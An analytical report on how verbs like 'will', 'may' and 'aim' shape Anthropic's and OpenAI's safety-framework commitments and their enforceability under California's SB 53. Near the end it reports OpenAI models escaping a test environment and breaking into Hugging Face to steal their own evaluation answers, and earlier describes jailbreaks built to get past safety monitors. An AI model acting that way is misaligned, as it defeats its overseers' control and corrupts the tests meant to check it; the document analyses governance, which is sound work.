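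With the figure of 200 employees, Anthropic openly loosened a duty. Until July 2026, it had to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In its change log, Anthropic acknowledges the reduction and explains that some information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Google DeepMind's log, by comparison, lists only additions and improvements.

### External review, sentence by sentence

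Section 3.6 of version 3.4 deals with outside experts who check the Risk Reports. In about two pages, Anthropic uses nearly every kind of wording discussed so far.

| Wording | Kind | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will work toward a practice of seeking" public reviews | Attempt | Making no reasonable effort to arrange them |
| "At a minimum, we will complete a full external review process", under two conditions | Result | Both conditions hold and nobody completes a review |
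| "we will conduct a public or private external review" if the oversight trust asks | Result | Refusing a request |
| "We will ask the external reviewers" for public comments within 30 days | Result, but the act is only to ask | Not asking |
| "We will try to work toward" finishing reviews before the board considers the report | Attempt | Making no effort at all |
| "may require this later" | Permissive | Nothing |
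| A reviewing organisation "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic" | Prohibition | Choosing one that owns shares in the company |
| "We expect that we will also invest some time" in reviewers' questions | Forecast | Nothing, though ignoring every question would prove it wrong |
| Apart from confidential matters, reviewers "will not be restricted" in what they publish | Result | Blocking criticism that reveals nothing confidential |

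The opening sentence commits Anthropic only to working toward a practice of seeking reviews, which reviewers might decline to do. "Will try to work toward" is weaker still, because Anthropic could satisfy it by doing little more than thinking about the practice. Anthropic explains its caution by saying that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and that it is treating them as an experiment, which is a fair reason not to promise a finished system.

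"Will ask" is probably the most accurate verb available, even though it looks evasive. An independent reviewer must be free to decline or to take longer, so Anthropic cannot promise that comments will appear within 30 days, only that it will ask for them. "We expect that we will" is an odd choice for answering the reviewers' questions, because whether to answer is entirely up to Anthropic. Committing to "We will answer reasonable questions" would have added very little burden.

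"May not" in the rule on financial interests is clearly a prohibition, because it follows "at a minimum" in a list of qualities that reviewers need. The same rule bars the people who do the review, and their superiors, from having close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. A neighbouring rule on incentives uses the weaker "should not" and is aimed at teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm with just one client outside the industry would satisfy it.

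Anthropic has done more than these sentences require, and its weakly worded promise led to a published disagreement within three months of the new policy. Its February report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

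Two more reviews covered the August report. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In a full review under section 3.6, a right to veto publication would be hard to reconcile with the promise not to restrict reviewers. But if the conditions for a mandatory review had not been met, Anthropic was still only working toward a practice, and holding a veto broke no promise.

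Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR used wide access for a broader study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could state its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said that the removed information could speed up other developers.

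### When a full review becomes compulsory

The promise to complete a full review applies when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. Redactions are significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide this independently, which is better than leaving the decision to management alone.

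Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only "if we conclude that" it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a very high bar. The bar has also moved, partly through a change of verb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required, among other things, a doubling of the pace of AI progress such that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Version 3.4 requires that this greater acceleration "seems likely". That is a stricter test, so the firm commitment "will complete" now applies in fewer cases.

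Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with an example. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled if developers make the 81-fold gain in a single year. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

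In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not. Under the policy, though, only Anthropic's conclusion counts, so the duty to complete a review would not have applied even if METR had been certain that the models had crossed the threshold.

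On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as Zinner quotes it, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

Both statements can be true, because one concerns the pace of research and the other a single model. But section 3.6 applies to a *model* that crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that the next Risk Report covers no highly capable model, even though it has declared the threshold met. Its critics could answer that the policy defines the threshold partly by the pace of progress, so a company that has met it must have models that count. If Anthropic withholds the kind of evidence it withheld from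 METR's public study, the report will probably be significantly redacted too. Whether a full review is compulsory will then depend on whether the report covers a highly capable model.

The table of company plans complicates this because, at the same threshold, Anthropic lists Risk Reports "subject to external review by at least one" qualified outsider and does not mention redactions. Read alone, that entry would require a review of every such report. But a footnote calls the column an overview, which suggests that the narrower rule in section 3.6 prevails.

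The oversight trust could avoid the argument by requesting a review, a power it has had since April. The trust had not used that power when Mowshowitz examined the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* and urged it to do so next time.

### Honest wording and broken trust

The best argument for version 3 is that a company should not publish a promise it does not expect to keep. If Anthropic would keep developing models while less careful rivals moved ahead, the old wording misled everyone who relied on it, and the new wording gives them a more accurate idea of what to expect. The old wording also hid the risk from the industry as a whole. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use Risk Reports to signal that it considers this risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

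Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, also defended it on practical grounds. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The 2024 review supports this in at least one case, since the three-month interval made teams hurry their tests. Karnofsky was enthusiastic about the roadmap, the Risk Reports and the move toward external review. Karnofsky denied that the change was a response to high risk from current models or to a sudden loss of hope in regulation.

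The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the old promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the second of Zvi Mowshowitz's two posts about the change, charges that Anthropic broke promises that many people "relied upon when making important decisions". Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document, which it could amend. That reply works well enough for changes to testing intervals, but it is less convincing for the central promise, which mattered mainly because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became expensive.

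There is good evidence that Anthropic invited people to rely on its conduct. Amodei writes that many of the company's thousands of recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and describes asking them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Amodei does not name the promise about training and deployment as one of those practices. But a recruit who chose Anthropic partly for that promise was doing what the company hoped for, and could reasonably feel let down when it withdrew the promise.

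The timing also weakens the defence. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year before it happened, so he began in early 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Outsiders therefore continued to rely on the policy's wording for months while the person who would lead its replacement was arguing against parts of it. However, one employee's doubts do not make a company's promise insincere, and Anthropic may have needed the year to settle on an alternative.

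The new wording can be more honest even if the change was a breach of trust. Someone who admits they can't repay a loan as promised is being honest, but they still owe the money.

Mowshowitz writes in the second post that version 3 is designed to be flexible, so its exact wording deserves less attention than usual. That is largely right for the safety plans, but less so for the reporting duties. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, but wrote in August that this had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information, "some of it rather alarming".

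Anthropic could have been honest about competition and still kept more of the old promise. It could have written that it will not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards unless it has strong evidence that a less careful rival is about to build one. That wording would have admitted the promise's limit and required Anthropic to produce the evidence before going ahead, whereas the appendix leaves it free to proceed when evidence is lacking.

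## OpenAI's present-tense rules and a dispute over what they required

Anthropic states most of its firm commitments with "will", while OpenAI often uses the plain present. The central rule in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reads "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". High is the lower of two capability thresholds, below Critical. OpenAI applies both to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

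### Rule, promise or description

Suppose a restaurant prints "We do not cook with peanuts" on its menu. As a description, the sentence is false only if the kitchen was using peanuts when the menu was printed. As a house rule, it is broken if a cook adds peanuts, unless the owner has changed the rule first. As a promise to customers, it is broken even if the owner approved the peanuts, because a diner with an allergy relied on the menu.

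OpenAI's sentence can also be read as a description, a rule or a promise. If OpenAI released a High model with weak safeguards, the description might still have been true when it was published. The release would break the rule unless someone with authority had waived it, and it would break the promise even with a waiver.

OpenAI's present-tense sentences are better read as rules than as descriptions of its practice. When OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, it wrote that its most advanced models "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology or cybersecurity, so there was hardly any practice to describe. OpenAI also states the rule more strongly elsewhere, saying that it "won't deploy" models that could pose such risks and that High systems "must have" sufficient safeguards. Employees can report "potential violations of this policy", which implies that the policy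 sets requirements.

There is also good evidence that the rule is a promise. OpenAI refers to "our commitments" and wants the public to be able to "trust in our adherence to this policy". Fortune (2026) read the rule as a promise, reporting that the company "will not release" a High model without first adding safeguards.

Other present-tense sentences in the framework are only descriptions. For example, "We invest deeply in developing or adopting new science-backed evaluations" names no act that OpenAI must perform or avoid before a release, so almost nothing OpenAI did would contradict it.

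### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI published the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The framework used two scores for each model's dangerous abilities, one from before OpenAI added safeguards and one from after. Its release rule excluded any model whose second, "post-mitigation" score was above medium.

Fortune (2025) presented version 2 as a loosening, because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk score after safeguards. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if it was well enough protected.

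The bigger change was in how OpenAI decides whether the protection is good enough. In version 2, it dropped the second score, calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun the capability tests on the protected model. That criticism is fair, since a model that refuses every question in a test may answer them all once someone finds a jailbreak. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This may be a better way to assess safety, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

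OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Most of the new requirements concern procedure. OpenAI identifies how harm could occur, chooses safeguards against each possibility, sets a threshold for how well they must work, and puts the results in a Safeguards Report. But it sets those thresholds case by case, and the framework contains none. A reviewer called the High standard "super vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

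The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, shows how broadly the word "sufficiently" can be interpreted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would get past one of its monitors on all six sample requests, and found six such jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a jailbreak that obtained forbidden answers to 78% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries allowed for each request.

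OpenAI nevertheless judged the risk sufficiently minimised. Its main reasons were that such jailbreaks are hard to discover, that monitoring can still catch people who use them, and that the company can respond quickly when they become public. An expert could disagree without being able to show that OpenAI had broken the rule.

### Safeguards that are only "potential"

The appendix on safeguards in version 2 also mixes firm and loose wording. High systems "must have" safeguards, but OpenAI describes the ones it lists against misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "illustrative examples of potential safeguards" and tells readers not to treat the list as definitive. The examples include blocking unsafe requests, checking users' identities and requiring human approval for a model's actions.

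OpenAI could therefore release a High model without checking anyone's identity and still comply with the framework, as long as it considered its other safeguards sufficient. A flexible list makes some sense because the best protection depends on the product. For example, identity checks do nothing against a model that acts on its own.

The part on protecting the models themselves is stricter. OpenAI writes, "We will require the following practices for High capability models", and these include multi-factor authentication for employees and regular audits by outside firms. Letting staff log in with only a password would breach this requirement.

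### Tests of fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected in April 2025 that OpenAI had quietly stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had committed to running its evaluations on both base models and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, because an attacker might fine-tune a model too. For example, extra training on virology papers could make a model that knows little about growing viruses more useful to a terrorist.

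Version 2 says that tests "should be tailored" to the access OpenAI expects people to have, and gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Releasing a model without any fine-tuned test would have breached the 2023 wording, but it would not breach the 2025 wording, at least if OpenAI keeps the model's weights private.

Adler was also right that the change log omits this. In the log's entry on testing, OpenAI says it will "consider a range of techniques" to approximate what a determined attacker could get from a model, which makes the edit look like an addition.

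The loss is only partial, because OpenAI still tests versions that almost never refuse, and removing refusals is one of the main reasons an attacker would fine-tune a model. OpenAI also treats "enabling finetuning" for customers as a change that can bring an existing model back under the framework. The remaining gap is that if someone stole the weights of a model OpenAI had never fine-tuned for dangerous work, nobody would know how much more dangerous the thief could make it.

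A separate footnote covers models that OpenAI itself derives from an earlier model that fell below High. These "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. "Ordinarily" makes this a default that allows exceptions. A critic would have to show that OpenAI had reason to expect a large increase and ignored it.

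### Firm rules and the people who apply them

Several firm sentences in version 2 depend on others that say who decides, or when OpenAI may do something else.

| Firm wording | Wording elsewhere | What would still be a clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not deploy" High models until risks are sufficiently minimised | The chief executive or a delegate makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks" | Releasing a High model with no safeguards at all |
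| "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" before deployment | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case is covered | Releasing a new frontier model without running the tests |
| High systems "must have" sufficient safeguards | OpenAI "could adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards | Making that adjustment without acknowledging it publicly |
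| "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI "expect[s] to further update" the framework before any model becomes Critical | Continuing without having specified any |

The chief executive's power to accept residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the chief executive only decides whether OpenAI has met the standard, and would break the rule by releasing a model whose safeguards they thought insufficient. On the broad reading, the chief executive may accept whatever risk is left and release the model even if the safeguards don't meet the standard.

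The narrow reading fits the words "must have" better, but the two readings are hard to tell apart in practice. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and may decide without it, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision but is not required to. If a leaked memo showed that the group had opposed a release, it would prove that the chief executive disagreed with the group, which the framework allows, but not that the chief executive had considered the safeguards insufficient.

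### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

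The argument concerned one row of a table in the framework. It has a column for the capability, a column for the risk and a column for the safeguards:

| Column | Relevant wording in the High cybersecurity row |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| Associated risk of severe harm | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of all other risks |
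| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | OpenAI must have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", which an appendix describes, "for large-scale internal deployment" |

The critics read the safeguards column literally. It does not mention autonomy, so in their view OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment if a model is High in cybersecurity and the company uses it widely internally.

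In the system card, OpenAI replied that the wording "is ambiguous". It said the "intended meaning" was that these safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, so on its reading the requirement did not apply.

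Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that, after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz also found the passage clear and thought the stricter rule was the better policy anyway.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The heading "Risk-specific" suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column, and the only misalignment risk there involves autonomy. That risk may not arise if a model can't act alone for long.

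The critics still have the better case, for two reasons. First, the safeguards entry has its own condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added another there.

The second reason comes from the appendix that the entry cites, where OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a company can use to show that a misaligned model is safe enough, with tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. Under the appendix, then, a lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. On OpenAI's reading, a model that lacks autonomy never triggers the requirement, so OpenAI has nothing to demonstrate.

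A separate table on emerging risks complicates this a little. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area. The most natural reading is that autonomy combined with any High capability triggers the report. That shows OpenAI had the combination in mind, but it also makes the cybersecurity entry largely redundant if that entry requires autonomy too.

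Calling the wording "ambiguous" is therefore generous to OpenAI, though a careful reader could have reached OpenAI's interpretation. Even if the wording was ambiguous, that would not help OpenAI under the UNIDROIT principle that unclear terms count against whoever supplied them.

### Whether the model was autonomous

Even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, it still had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to Nolan, it also relied on the judgement of internal experts.

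The evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's testers found that the model kept producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. In OpenAI's simulated networks, it solved 80% of the attack scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model completed none of the realistic multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular gave it.

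OpenAI assumed that the model had High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure that either. The first assumption is the cautious one, and OpenAI gave no reason for not taking the same approach to autonomy, where the tests were weaker.

If the clause did apply, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it complied. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". It could have tried to show compliance in other ways, such as with evidence that the model reliably follows instructions. It said that monitoring suggested the model had a low tendency to misbehave, but did not present this as meeting the High standard.

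### How much depended on the verb

Both sides accepted that the safeguards were compulsory if the condition held, but they disagreed about what the condition was. Almost none of the dispute concerned the verb. OpenAI never argued that "require" merely described its habits, or that an entry under "guidelines" was only advice. A reader who checked only whether OpenAI had used "will", "must" or "may" would have found nothing to worry about.

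The grammar did contribute to the dispute, because the entry is a fragment with no subject and no "if" clause. If OpenAI had written "If a model is High in cybersecurity and capable of long-range autonomy, we will apply these safeguards", it would have had to decide in 2025 when the safeguards applied. Instead, OpenAI left that decision until a model was ready for release, when the stricter answer would have been harder to adopt.

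OpenAI published its clarification in the system card that accompanied the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand, which seems right even if one accepts OpenAI's account of what it meant. A company can misdraft a rule in good faith, but outsiders can't tell a sincere correction from a convenient one if it appears on the day the rule first matters. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Adler's remark that companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework, and itself objects that they also write the standards.

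### "Halt further development"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to halt development.

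The instruction is "halt further development", and Nolan treats it as a pledge. The dispute was again over the condition for halting. A model can reach the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the incident but acknowledged that the phrase about severity left room for dispute, since the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold.

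Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. On OpenAI's own reading, safeguards against misalignment should therefore have been in place by then for any large-scale internal use. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, which suggests that the models were running internally without them.

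On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in another model, Astra. The company paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on two details of the wording.

The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards for the Critical level. Under this entry alone, OpenAI could end the halt as soon as it had written a standard, but a different sentence requires safeguards that actually minimise the risk during development. OpenAI also need not publish the standard, and the appendix to version 2 covers only the High level. OpenAI listed new controls in its August announcement, so it may well have specified the safeguards in time, but an outsider cannot tell when the duty to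 halt began or ended.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it two days later.

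In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. That forecast appears to have been wrong. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI was still promising, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definition of the Critical threshold. Because OpenAI wrote "expect", it broke no commitment, but the update would have told readers what safeguards a Critical model needs.

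### Stricter practice, unchanged text

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way, but none seems to have appeared by the end of November. So the sentence that OpenAI called ambiguous in February, and promised to make more explicit, apparently still reads as it did in 2025. OpenAI has published a separate compliance document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

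OpenAI's practice has changed much more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra described "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning a model has to pass before staff can use it. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

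The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests.

Version 2 did not clearly require that decision. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High or Critical model, but the framework sets no alignment score that a model must reach before release. OpenAI can rely on several claims, including good alignment and effective monitoring. It could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with heavier monitoring and argued that this was sufficient.

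OpenAI thus held itself to a stricter standard than its published framework required, as Google DeepMind has sometimes done. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch. But because the alignment standard is not in the framework, OpenAI could lower it for the next model without changing the published text, and outsiders could not see the change by comparing versions.

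## What hedged wording requires once the law makes developers follow their frameworks

Before 2026, a developer that broke its framework could expect criticism from people like Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, but usually faced no legal penalty. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the choice between "will" and "may" can affect whether a company has broken the law.

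### What the law requires and what the company adds

The act applies most fully to a "large frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. If it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

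The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. This part of the act therefore requires a company to explain its approach to outside assessment, but not to hire an assessor. A company that writes "An outside firm will assess every new model" takes on that duty, and the act makes it enforceable. The company could instead write "An outside firm may assess new models", which addresses the topic without committing it to use one.

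Other duties apply however a company words its framework. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

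These duties override some of the hedges discussed in earlier sections. For example, xAI's 2025 framework said only that the company "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. The act makes notification mandatory when a critical safety incident endangers lives, but most of its definitions of such an incident require that harm has already occurred. If xAI learned that someone was using Grok to prepare an attack on a power grid, the incident duty would probably not yet apply, and notifying law enforcement would still be optional under xAI's framework.

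Google DeepMind only "aims" to tell governments about a dangerous model. California law requires a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. This duty covers only part of what a government might want to know, but a developer that only tries to send the summary has not met it.

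### Ten models and an attorney general

Suppose the company that releases ten models and tests seven is now a large frontier developer, and its framework contains the sentence about testing. The table shows what the attorney general would have to prove to win a penalty.

| Wording | What the attorney general would have to prove | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "We will test every model before release." | The company released three models without testing them | Statute: duty to comply |
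| "We aim to test every model before release." | The company did not make a reasonable effort to test the three | Inference |
| "We plan to test every model before release." | The company had no such plan, or never put it into practice | Statute's rule on false statements for the first; inference for the second |
| "We expect to test every model before release." | The forecast was misleading when the company published it | Inference from the rule on false statements |
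| "We may test models before release." | A breach of some other duty, because the company could test no models and still comply | Inference |
| "We will test every model before release where feasible." | The company could feasibly have tested at least one of the three | Inference |

The law firm O'Melveny describes the penalties in the same way. However, Stelling and colleagues write that what counts as violating a framework "remains legally unclear". The answers about hedged wording are therefore predictions of how a court might read the act.

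Wording that promises a result is the easiest to enforce, and the act treats even honest failures to keep such promises quite strictly. Its good-faith exception covers only the rule against false or misleading statements, so a company that promised to test every model and forgot one has still failed to comply. Anthropic finished evaluations three days late in 2024, which would also have been a violation, though the penalty depends on severity and few attorneys general would bother to sue. The act does not specify how to count violations. Three untested models could be three violations, with a maximum total penalty of $3 million, or a single failure of the company's testing programme.

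If a framework says the developer will attempt something, a court would need a standard for how much effort is enough. The UNIDROIT test of what a reasonable firm would do is a natural candidate, but it comes from contract principles and does not bind a California court interpreting this act. The attorney general would need evidence such as test budgets, staff assignments and messages about why the launches went ahead. An email in which someone proposed skipping the tests to beat a rival would be strong evidence.

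The word "implement" may give a stated plan more force than it has in ordinary speech. If a company writes "We plan to test every model" and never hires a tester, it arguably hasn't implemented its framework, even though an honest change of plan breaks no promise. But the penalty section refers to failing to comply with a framework, not failing to implement it, so the attorney general would have to argue that a company that hasn't implemented its framework hasn't complied with it either. The act directs courts to construe it liberally, which would help that argument.

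A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily a violation. But a large frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with its framework, and no frontier developer may make one about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a January memo showed that the test team could handle only six of that year's models, "We expect to test every model" would look misleading. The law makes an exception only for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable, so an honest but careless forecast might not qualify.

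Permissive wording is the hardest for the attorney general to enforce. If a framework consisted largely of things the company "may" do, the state could argue that it does not comply because it does not describe an approach to the required topics. The company could answer that deciding case by case is its approach. That answer is weakest for capability thresholds, because the act requires a description of thresholds "used by" the developer, and thresholds the company only might use are hard to describe that way.

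When a framework's wording appears to make a safeguard conditional, disputes over compliance center on the condition, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune described OpenAI's safety commitments as "now legally binding" when it reported the Midas Project's accusation against the company. To prove a violation, the attorney general would still have to show either that the framework required the safeguards even for a model without long-range autonomy, or that the model had such autonomy. The first depends on the framework's wording, and the second on OpenAI's tests and internal use of the model.

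Employees could supply some of this evidence. The act protects staff whose job is to deal with safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about what they reasonably believe is a violation. In the earlier example, a tester who received no computing time in October could reveal that the company itself had made testing infeasible. A tester whose company wrote only that it "may" test its models would have no broken testing commitment to report, but the act also protects reports of specific and substantial dangers to public safety.

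### Why hedging pays, and where it stops paying

A cautious lawyer at the ten-model company would suggest replacing "will" with "aim to". The company would then have to answer for its effort rather than for every missed test. This is a problem for a law based on voluntary promises, because the developer with the firmest framework takes on the most legal risk.

The penalty alone is a weak reason to hedge, though. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and the leading developers bring in far more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. A public finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules would probably harm it more than the fine would.

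The act lets a company weaken its framework but makes the change harder to hide. After a "material modification", the company must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic as welcoming the act because transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is accurate about quiet abandonment, but a company can still abandon a commitment and explain why afterwards, and the act sets no standard for the explanation.

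The act also does not define "material". In September 2025, before the act took effect, Google DeepMind changed "will" to "may" in its language on updating safety cases. The same edit today ought to count as material, since it turns a duty into a permission. The change log in version 3.1 omits changes that loosen the text. A log like that might not be enough if the omitted changes were material and the company used that framework to comply with the act.

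Hedging also limits what a company can truthfully claim about itself. A developer whose framework says it "may" test models could be in trouble if it told the public that the framework guarantees testing. With each release, the developer must also summarise the steps it took "to fulfill the requirements" of its framework, and if the framework contains few requirements, it will have little to summarise.

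California could still require more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, lists how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices the state faces at the start of implementation. If officials decided that describing an approach to safeguards means naming the safeguards, a framework full of "as appropriate" could fail to meet the requirement even if the company followed it perfectly.

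A company's choice of verbs could matter in New York and Illinois as well as California, though not necessarily in the same way. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie report describes both states' approaches as inspired by California's.

### The EU Code puts the verbs in the law's companion text

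The European Union gives developers less freedom to choose their own obligations. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories then supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

The Code uses firm verbs for the signatories. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text for a hypothetical developer, quotes the opening commitment: "Signatories commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". Under the Code, this framework "will contain a high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures". METR interprets this description as including how the company will meet the Code's commitments on assessing and reducing risk.

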